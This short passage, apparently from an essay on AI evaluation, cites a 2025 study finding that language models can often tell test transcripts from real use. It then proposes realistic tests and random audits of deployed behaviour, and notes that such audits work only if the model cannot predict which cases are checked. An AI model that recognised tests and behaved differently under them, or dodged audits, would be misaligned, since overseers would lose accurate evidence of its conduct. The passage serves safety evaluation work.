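In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this kind of recognition by asking models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The result doesn't show that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. It is also more than a year old, and newer models may be better at the task.

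Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for instance by building them from records of real use. They can also check a random sample of the model's work in service. This measures its behaviour directly, as long as the model can't detect which cases they will check. But such checks, like monitoring vehicles on the road, reveal a failure only after it has happened.
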